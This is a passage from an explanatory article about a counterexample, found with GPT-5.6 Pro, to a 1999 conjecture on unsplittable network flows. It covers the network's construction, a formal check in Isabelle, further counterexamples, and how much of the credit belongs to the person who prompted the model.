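Using zero-cost routes for all three also breaks these limits. A permitted unsplittable flow therefore uses at least two routes with a nonzero cost, and its total cost is at least 60, which is 2 more than that of the fractional flow and disproves the conjecture.

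Each of the three customers has two routes, so there are eight unsplittable flows, four of which are permitted. One of these four uses no free route and costs 90. The other three each use one free route and cost 60. This does not contradict the 1999 theorem, which requires only that at least one of the eight be permitted.

Each of the three pairs overloads its link by 16, one more than the permitted overload of 15, which is the smallest possible margin in whole numbers. If an overload of 16 were permitted, any two shipments could travel free and the cost would fall to 30.

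### Shares that add up to 16/15

The fractional flow sends 5/15, 4/10 and 5/15 of the three shipments by the free routes. These shares are 1/3, 2/5 and 1/3, and they add up to 16/15. Because each paid route costs 30 for a whole shipment, the cost of any flow in this network is

30 × (3 − the sum of the free shares).

For a permitted unsplittable flow the sum is 0 or 1, so the cost is at least 60. An average of such flows also has a sum of at most 1, so its cost is at least 60 too. The fractional flow is not such an average, because its sum is 1 + 1/15, which puts its cost 30/15 = 2 below 60. In the toll example of the first section, the same triangle of conflicts allowed half of each shipment to go free, for a sum of 3/2. The sum in Rybin's network is only slightly above 1 because the limits on its links depend on the fractional flow itself.

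This dependence makes a counterexample hard to build. Sending more goods by the free routes raises the sum of the shares, but it also raises the fractional loads on the shared links, and the limits rise with them. If customer 2 receives 5 units free instead of 4, the shares add up to 7/6, but the limits on the three shared links become 40, 30 and 25, so every pair of shipments just fits. With only 3 units free, all pairs are still blocked, but the shares add up to 29/30 and the fractional flow costs 61. If the other numbers stay fixed, any amount above 3⅓ and below 5 works, and 4 is the only whole number in that range.

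The construction works only because the demands are unequal. To block customers 1 and 3, the fractional load on u → v has to be less than 15, and it is 5 + 4 + 5 = 14. If all three demands were 15, the free shares would add up to 14/15, which is too little. But customer 2 wants only 10 units, so its 4 units count as 2/5 instead of 4/15, and the sum rises to 16/15.

### Consistency with the older theorems

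Skutella's theorem does not apply to this network because 15 is not a whole multiple of 10. The network is also not series-parallel. Afrasyab observed that ignoring the directions of the links and replacing each customer with a direct connection between its two neighbours leaves s, u, v and w with every pair joined. This pattern is the standard obstacle to being series-parallel.

The same pattern can be drawn without crossings, as a triangle with a fourth point in the middle, so Rybin's network is planar. It also has no loops, so both theorems of Traub and colleagues apply to it. With an allowance of 2D = 30, the limits on the three shared links are 54, 44 and 39. All three shipments can then travel at zero cost, with loads of 40, 40 and 25.

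The theorem without costs also holds here, because if only customer 1 is served free, no link's load differs from its fractional load by more than 10. So the counterexample is consistent with the planar results, and it shows that the 2D in the cost version can't be reduced to D even for planar networks.

### What Isabelle checked

By 27 July, five days after Rybin's post, Afrasyab had checked the example with a program that worked out all six routes from the list of links and tested all eight unsplittable flows in exact fractions. Ramos and colleagues went further with Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic. They defined routes, demands, loads and costs for finite flow problems in general, entered Rybin's network, and proved three things about it:

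1. Each customer can be reached by exactly two routes, the ones in the table above.
2. The fractional flow delivers every demand and costs 58.
3. Any unsplittable flow that exceeds no fractional load by more than 15 uses at least two paid routes and costs at least 60.

The first step matters because an overlooked combination of links could have provided a cheaper route. The other two together contradict the conjecture.

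Ramos and colleagues also addressed two versions of the conjecture, one requiring the overload to be at most D and the other requiring it to be strictly less than D. They disproved the "at most" version, which also disproves the strict one, because any flow with an overload less than D also has an overload of at most D.

AI helped write the proofs, but this does not weaken the result, because Isabelle checked the final versions. A reader still has to confirm that the definitions match the conjecture. The definitions fill about two pages and closely follow the usual statement. The entry does not prove the 1999 theorem or cover other networks.

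### More counterexamples on the same network

Ge and colleagues worked out exactly which numbers produce a counterexample on Rybin's network. Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the demands, and let a, b and c be the amounts that the fractional flow sends to the three customers by the free routes. Suitable fees exist if and only if

- d₁ + d₂ > a + b + D
- d₁ + d₃ > a + b + c + D
- d₂ + d₃ > b + c + D
- a/d₁ + b/d₂ + c/d₃ > 1

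The first three conditions block the three pairs, and the fourth puts the shares outside the conflict polytope. Rybin's numbers satisfy them, with 25 > 24, 30 > 29, 25 > 24 and 16/15 > 1. Ge and colleagues also proved that if any fees work for a given fractional flow, then fees charged only on the last link of each paid route, as in Rybin's example, work too.

The conditions also require customer 2 to have the smallest demand, which must be more than half the largest. If the largest demand is D, the smallest is ρD and the middle one is σD, then σ must exceed ρ² / (3ρ − ρ² − 1). For example, if the largest demand is 15 and the smallest is 10, the middle one must be more than 12.

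Given these results, GPT-5.6 Pro produced six more examples in whole numbers by sending d₁ − d₂, 2d₂ − D − 1 and d₃ − d₂ units by the free routes, so that every pair of shipments breaks a limit by exactly one unit. Rybin's own example follows the same rule. The smallest new example has demands 9, 7 and 9, free amounts 2, 4 and 2, and fees 7, 9 and 7. Its fractional flow costs 125, and the cheapest permitted unsplittable flow costs 126.

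A variant of the recipe shows how large an allowance this network can defeat. Let the demands be D, βD and D, and suppose each pair of free shipments is to overload some link by λD. The free amounts are then (1 − β)D, (2β − λ)D and (1 − β)D, and the shares add up to

4 − 2β − λ/β.

This exceeds 1 only if 2β + λ/β is less than 3. For a given λ, the minimum of 2β + λ/β is 2√(2λ), so λ must be less than 9/8. Making the demands of customers 1 and 3 unequal only lowers the sum. With demands of 160, 120 and 160 and free amounts of 40, 61 and 40, each pair overloads a link by 179, or about 1.12 times the largest demand. Rybin's network can therefore refute the conjecture for allowances somewhat larger than D, but not for allowances of 9/8 × D or more.

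### Counterexamples on other networks

Removing the three paid links from Rybin's network leaves a tree in which every customer has one route, so there is nothing to split and the conjecture holds trivially. Ge and colleagues asked which shortcuts turn this tree into a counterexample. They allowed at most one new link into each customer, starting from an earlier point on the customer's route. One or two shortcuts are never enough. Three can be placed in 18 ways, or 12 if one treats customers 2 and 3 as interchangeable, and only Rybin's placement gives a counterexample.

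Other trees give counterexamples of a different kind. On one with four customers, GPT-5.6 Pro found an instance with demands 13, 12, 10 and 13 in which the conflicts do not form a triangle. Customer 4 cannot be served free together with customer 1 or customer 3. Any two of customers 1, 2 and 3 can be served free, but not all three. At most two of the four shipments can therefore travel free, while the shares that the fractional flow sends free add up to 1561/780, just over 2. Each paid route costs 780, so the fractional flow costs 1,559 and every permitted unsplittable flow costs at least 1,560.

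A wider search covered trees with three to five customers and up to twelve points. It found counterexamples starting from 94 differently shaped trees, three of them with three customers. The conjecture therefore also fails on networks other than Rybin's, although most of these examples are larger than his.

Afrasyab proved a more general result about conflicts. For any list of forbidden combinations of customers, each containing at least two, there is a network in which the allowance D rules out exactly the sets of free shipments that contain a forbidden combination. The construction adds customers solely to obstruct the others. The result shows how expressive the overload limits are, but it doesn't strengthen the refutation. For the ring of five conflicts mentioned in the first section, an allowance of two thirds of the largest demand is enough to avoid any extra cost.

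### The two-sided conjecture falls as well

In 2022 Morell and Skutella proposed an alternative that ignores costs. They conjectured that a network without loops always has an unsplittable flow in which each link's load differs from its fractional load by at most D in either direction. Rybin's network satisfies this, so his example did not disprove the alternative. Bérczi, Liu and colleagues (2026) disproved it a few weeks later, in August, in *Weighted Equitability and Matroid-Constrained Discrepancy*.

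Their main counterexample is about assigning tasks, a special case of the flow problem. Tasks of various sizes arrive one after another, and a plan divides each task among several people. The aim is to give each task to just one of these people so that, at every moment, nobody's total differs from their planned total by more than the size of the largest task.

The smallest version of the counterexample has 24 tasks in four blocks of six. Each block has three people of its own, and a thirteenth person takes part in all the blocks. The largest tasks have size 43. In each block, the thirteenth person is due 27 units from each of two such tasks, 54 in total. If this person takes both, someone else in the block ends up at least 44 units away from their plan. To avoid that, the thirteenth person can take at most one, and so falls at least 11 units behind in each block. After four blocks the shortfall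 is at least 44, which is more than the size of the largest task. With more blocks, the unavoidable error approaches 1.1 times the largest task.

As with Rybin's example, AI systems found the counterexamples first, and Bérczi and colleagues then simplified them. They also give a simpler network that refutes Morell and Skutella's conjecture directly.

### Which weaker forms survive

The special cases proved before 2026 still hold, as does the planar theorem with an allowance of 2D. The most important open question is whether some fixed multiple of D is enough to preserve the cost on every network. Rybin's example does not affect that question, since his network needs at most 9/8 × D.

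Swamy and colleagues had found a possible route to a positive answer in October 2025, when they proved that the two-sided conjecture would imply the cost version with an allowance of 2D. The two-sided conjecture is now known to be false, but their method also works with larger errors. Suppose an algorithm can turn any fractional flow into an unsplittable one with an error of at most E on every link, using only links that already carry flow. To round a fractional flow x without raising its cost, one then takes two steps:

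1. Find the cheapest fractional flow y whose load on every link is within E of that of x.
2. Apply the algorithm to y, ignoring costs, to get an unsplittable flow z.

Each step changes a load by at most E, so z is within 2E of x. The flow z also costs no more than x. Because z uses only links that y uses, one can move a small distance from y in the direction x − z without making any load negative. Swamy and colleagues show that, for a small enough step, the new flow is also within E of x. It can't be cheaper than y, since y was the cheapest such flow. Moving in the direction x − z therefore does not lower the cost, so x costs at least as much as z.

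Bérczi and colleagues leave open whether the two-sided conjecture holds with an error of 2D. If it does, this method gives the cost version of the 1999 theorem on all networks, with an allowance of 4D.

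## What Rybin contributed to the discovery

Rybin told HSE University that his role was to choose the problem, persist and verify the solution. By his account, GPT-5.6 Pro produced the mathematics, and the chat he shared supports this. How much his training mattered therefore depends on whether those three tasks required a mathematician's expertise.

### Six years with the conjecture

Rybin learned of the conjecture in 2020, in his fourth year at HSE. He says he immediately wanted to prove or disprove it and spent weeks trying both. He went back to it from time to time, alone and with OpenAI's models o1 and o3. The attempts with models can't have started before late 2024, when OpenAI released o1.

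Rybin is the only source for this history. None of the six papers listed on his homepage in January 2026 is about unsplittable flow, and he did not tell HSE what the earlier attempts had produced.

If the account is right, Rybin took the same problem to three models, and only the newest solved it. He doesn't say how long he let the older models work or what he asked them, so the comparison is rough. But he had known the problem for years by then, and the obvious change was the model.

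### Four prompts and 324 minutes

Ge and colleagues reprint the four prompts and give the model's reasoning time for each.

| Prompt | Words | Reasoning time | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 21 | 53 minutes | thousands of test cases, no counterexample |
| 2 | 9 | 89 minutes | partial results |
| 3 | 15 | 94 minutes | partial results |
| 4 | 12 | 88 minutes | the seven-point network |

The prompts total 57 words. The reasoning took 5 hours and 24 minutes, which Rybin rounds to five hours. He says the problem had been open for 27 years, counting from the 1999 theorem, though in his post he gave the figure as about 30 years. The problem had been open for 26 and a half years if counted from Goemans's communication of January 2000.

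Press accounts differ more from the chat. There, the model started work at the first prompt and spent most of an hour on it, but HSE's interviewer, citing media reports, said that it had refused at first, then agreed and soon produced a solution. Rybin used the word "breakthrough" only in the first prompt and insisted on a complete answer in the later ones, though he recalls that he "kept insisting" on a breakthrough.

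In the first round, the model designed small network pieces, each meant to stop certain shipments from travelling free together, and tried to join them into one network. It tested each candidate by checking whether the fractional flow was an average of permitted unsplittable flows, which is the exact criterion. It reported trying 7,248 small layered networks and 378 larger random ones, without success.

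Joining the pieces created unintended routes. Suppose one customer's route runs through p and then q, and another's runs through r and then q. Because the routes meet at q, either customer's goods can get there through p or r, so the two intended routes become four. The extra routes allowed shipments to avoid the conflicts, so the apparent counterexamples failed.

Rybin's second prompt asked the model to continue and find "a complete unconditional counterexample". The third asked for a clear strategy based on "deeper understanding of the problem structure". During these two rounds, the model proved that a counterexample cannot have equal demands and worked out why a design built around two customers had failed.

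A simple case with two customers shows the difficulty. Suppose each customer wants 15 units and their free routes share a link. Sending both whole shipments over the link would put 30 units on it, which breaks the limit only if the fractional flow puts less than 15 there. But then the fractional flow sends less than one whole shipment free in total, so sending one whole shipment free is cheaper than splitting both.

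The result about equal demands was already known, because it is a special case of Skutella's 2002 theorem. A specialist could have included that theorem in the first prompt, which might have saved the model some time. Rybin did not include it, although he had known about the conjecture for roughly six years.

The fourth prompt began "It's enough of partial results" and repeated the demand for a complete counterexample. This time the model returned the seven-point network. Ge and colleagues found no step in the chat that leads from the earlier failures to this particular network. They consider it plausible, but not established, that those failures narrowed the search.

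The choice of numbers is easier to follow. The model gave customers 1 and 3 the same demand, which it set to 1, and gave customer 2 a demand of β. It let a share r of each outer shipment and a share q of the middle one travel free. The network is then a counterexample if

- β(1 − q) > r
- 2r + βq < 1
- 2r + q > 1

The first condition blocks both pairs that include customer 2, the second blocks the pair of customers 1 and 3, and the third ensures that the fractional flow has a lower cost than any permitted whole routing. With β = 2/3, r = 1/3 and q = 2/5, the conditions become 2/5 > 1/3, 14/15 < 1 and 16/15 > 1. Multiplying the demands by 15 gives Rybin's values of 15, 10 and 15.

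Ge and colleagues later proved that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient when customers 1 and 3 are treated alike. The model's earlier claim was only that they were sufficient, and the chat doesn't contain enough of the derivation to judge how rigorous it was. The chat also doesn't show why the model charged fees on just three links.

### What the prompts gave away

The prompts contained almost no mathematical hints, though reports describe them as having none. The one technical instruction is in the first prompt, which asks for a counterexample to the "general (non-planar) case". This wording suggests that Rybin knew of the positive results on planar networks, but it pointed away from the answer, since the network the model found is planar, as Afrasyab showed.

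The word "counterexample" was the more useful piece of information. Rybin told the model to refute the conjecture rather than asking whether it was true, at a time when Traub and her co-authors had taken their planar theorems as a sign that it held. Ge and colleagues argue that a person could have found a counterexample by systematically searching small networks, but would probably have given up after a few failures because nobody knew that one existed. Rybin's prompt removed that uncertainty, or at least did not mention it.

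Rybin's training may have helped him guess that the conjecture was false. Someone who has spent weeks failing to prove a statement has some sense of where the proofs fail, which could have led him to ask for a disproof. He has not said so, however, and anyone can ask for a counterexample without a reason, at the risk of wasting an afternoon if the conjecture is true.

Rybin's habit of telling a model what to establish predates this chat. In September 2025, he gave GPT-5 a formula to prove. The model's procedure in July also resembles the search behind RXTX, in which a program proposed candidates and an exact method sorted them. Both similarities are inferences, and the second is little evidence of Rybin's influence, because he didn't ask for that procedure in any of his four prompts.

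Ge and colleagues' experiments show what expert guidance can add. They gave GPT-5.6 Pro their theory of the counterexample and asked for another on a "genuinely different" network. After about 75 minutes it returned a valid example with four customers, but removing one customer and an unneeded junction left Rybin's network. The researchers noticed this and wrote a precise definition of what would count as different, and the model then produced a new kind of network in about 50 minutes.

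In a separate run, they gave the model the precise definition and Rybin's example, but not the theory. It returned Rybin's network with one extra point that the paid routes to customers 1 and 2 now passed through. This network met the wording of the request but added nothing new. When they repeated the search with the theory, the model found another new kind of network, with five customers. They report only one run without the theory, so chance may explain some of the difference. Still, their guidance had specific mathematical content that visibly changed the answers, while Rybin's prompts had almost no mathematical content.

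### Choosing the problem

The strongest case that Rybin's background mattered is in his choice of the conjecture. He learned of it while studying mathematics, recognised that it was important and kept it in mind for about six years. His doctorate in combinatorial optimisation would also have taught him that a counterexample, if one existed, could be small and easy to check. That makes the conjecture a better target for a language model than a problem whose solution might take a hundred pages of argument. He has not given this as his reason, so it is an inference from his other work.

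But the conjecture had been in the literature for a quarter of a century, and Swamy and colleagues had described its status nine months earlier. Counterexamples found with AI were also in the news. Ge and colleagues cite four papers from May and June 2026 on such results in geometry, probability, combinatorics and operations research. Someone who had followed these results and looked up famous conjectures about networks could have chosen the same one.

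OpenAI soon showed that posing many problems to a model can largely replace choosing them carefully. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes how OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and, in October, released solutions to 372 of them. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372, or about 234, as fully solved, which is roughly one for every 17 problems posed. The average solution took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, less than Rybin's chat used.

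At that rate, a person who picked problems from a list without understanding them would need a few weeks to expect one success. That rate comes from a later effort, probably with a stronger model, so the odds in July were presumably worse. Good judgement about problems therefore mattered more for Rybin than it would have three months later. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, so choosing problems with small, checkable refutations is not the only way to succeed.

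Rybin also had a problem ready and tried it early, which owes as much to his habit of testing each new model as to his knowledge of networks. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol, another model of the same generation, its full public release in the same month as his chat, so few people who cared about unsplittable flow can have had long to try the new models on it.

### Persistence

The network appeared only in the fourth round, so Rybin would have had no counterexample if he had accepted any of the first three answers. His persistence was necessary in that sense, but it is less clear that it required specialist knowledge. A layman could also have read in the model's output that its candidates had failed and typed "continue".

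OpenAI used the same approach without a person urging the model on as it worked. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the company got a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture from GPT-5.6 Sol by telling it not to give up. The conjecture is that if a network stays connected when any single link is removed, one can choose loops that together cover every link exactly twice. If encouragement can be written into a prompt in advance, anyone can copy the technique.

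It's also unclear how much the wording of Rybin's prompts mattered. The later rounds gave the model more time and let it build on its earlier failures, so three messages reading "go on" might have worked as well. Nobody seems to have tested this by running the four prompts again, or plainer ones, on a model that had not seen the answer. The first successful run is the only evidence, and it isn't enough to tell whether GPT-5.6 Pro would have succeeded nine times in ten or once in fifty.

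Rybin's background does show in his longer-term persistence. He had failed to settle the conjecture for six years and still wanted to see it settled, whereas most people with a chatbot have no such conjecture in mind. I would not call that persistence expertise, but it did come from his education in mathematics.

### Verification

Before the counterexample was posted, someone had to check that the network refuted the actual conjecture. Models had produced plausible false proofs for years, and this one had already built networks that seemed to work until it counted the extra routes. The person checking the final answer had to know the exact terms of the conjecture and to look for such routes, and Rybin was well qualified to do this.

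The check requires only school arithmetic, and a careful reader who has the definition of the problem can do it in half an hour. Training mostly helps the reader be confident that nothing is missing from the definition.

The result also does not depend on Rybin's checking, since Afrasyab and Ramos and colleagues soon confirmed it independently. If Rybin had posted the network without checking it, mathematicians would still have known within days that it was right. His check protected him from the embarrassment of a false announcement, but it added little to the certainty that others now have.

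### Could a person have found the network?

HSE's interviewer asked Rybin whether a human researcher could have reached the result independently. He didn't answer the question, but said that the problem had been open for 27 years.

Ge and colleagues think it was possible but difficult. Seven labelled points allow 2⁴² different sets of one-way links. They calculate that even on the right network, only about one in 1.2 million choices of demands, split and fees gives a counterexample. They conclude that a brute-force search of the full space was almost impossible.

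That figure is the chance that a random choice works, so it overstates the difficulty. A systematic search of small whole numbers takes much less computation. One of the counterexamples on Rybin's network has demands of 9, 7 and 9. If no demand exceeds 9 and each customer has two routes, there are 54³ = 157,464 combinations of demands and splits to try. The search doesn't need to include fees, since the test for averages shows whether suitable ones exist.

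The number of networks is manageable too. With a source, three junctions in a fixed order and three customers who only receive goods, there are 18 possible links and 2¹⁸ = 262,144 networks. Multiplying the two numbers gives about 41 billion cases. Most can be ruled out immediately because not every customer has exactly two routes, so an ordinary computer could have done this search years ago.

This calculation is made in hindsight, since nobody knew that three customers and three junctions would be enough, or that two routes each would do. A researcher who ran such a search and found nothing would have learned little and published nothing. Still, the calculation implies that the discovery depended on deciding to look in the right place for long enough, not on deep theory or unusual computing power. Rybin, like many others in the field, had the training to write such a program at any time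 after 2020.

### Other people with other models

In *You Should Do a Breakthrough*, which takes its title from Rybin's first prompt, Zucker compares the result with the same week's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a much more famous problem in algebra. Anthropic's model Claude Fable found that counterexample while Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, was watching the World Cup final. Alpöge seems to have been even less involved than Rybin while the model was working. But he is also a trained mathematician, so the case doesn't show that an amateur would have known what to ask.

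Jared Zoneraich, a software entrepreneur, came closer to testing that. On the day of Rybin's post, he showed it to Devin, an AI agent built mainly for programming, and reported that Devin had solved other open graph problems. If he was right, a person could get such results within hours without a background in network flows or six years of interest in a conjecture.

Others doubted Zoneraich's claims, which carry little weight without independent checks like those that Rybin's network received. An "open" problem may be one that experts have tried to solve for decades, or only one that somebody once listed and nobody looked at again. An agent can also solve an easier problem than the one intended, as GPT-5.6 Pro did when it added a point to Rybin's network. Telling these cases apart takes knowledge of the field. Zoneraich also started from Rybin's success, which had just shown that the method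 could work. His report is therefore weak evidence that expertise was unnecessary, though it suggests that an amateur would miss expertise most when judging whether an answer is worth announcing.

A better-supported comparison is with a related conjecture by Liu and Reis about dividing tasks among people. Bérczi and colleagues report that Muffatti disproved it, also with the help of AI. The disproof came within weeks of Rybin's post.

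### Who gets the credit

Specialists describe Rybin's role in the discovery differently. Bérczi and colleagues write that Rybin disproved the conjecture, "assisted by AI". Ramos and colleagues say that he announced the counterexample. Afrasyab also says that Rybin announced it, and adds that it came from a "shared GPT-5.6 Pro investigation". Ge and colleagues call the counterexample "ChatGPT-generated" but refer to it throughout as Rybin's.

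"Announced" is the description of Rybin's role that best fits the evidence. The network, the numbers and the argument all came from the model, so if either assisted the other, Rybin assisted the model. He describes his role more modestly and more accurately than Bérczi and colleagues do. Because he published the chat, readers can check for themselves how little he contributed.

Rybin says many network flow researchers, including some at MIT, emailed him after the news. He doesn't name them or say what they wrote. He doesn't mention hearing from Goemans, who is a professor at MIT.

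Public replies to his LinkedIn post were more sceptical, or at least more curious about the method. According to Ge and colleagues, people asked whether an ordinary search program would have been more efficient, what was special about the network, why nobody had found so small an example before, and which ideas the model had used. Readers could not answer any of these questions from Rybin's four prompts. Ge and colleagues had to develop their own theory to address most of them in their paper that November.
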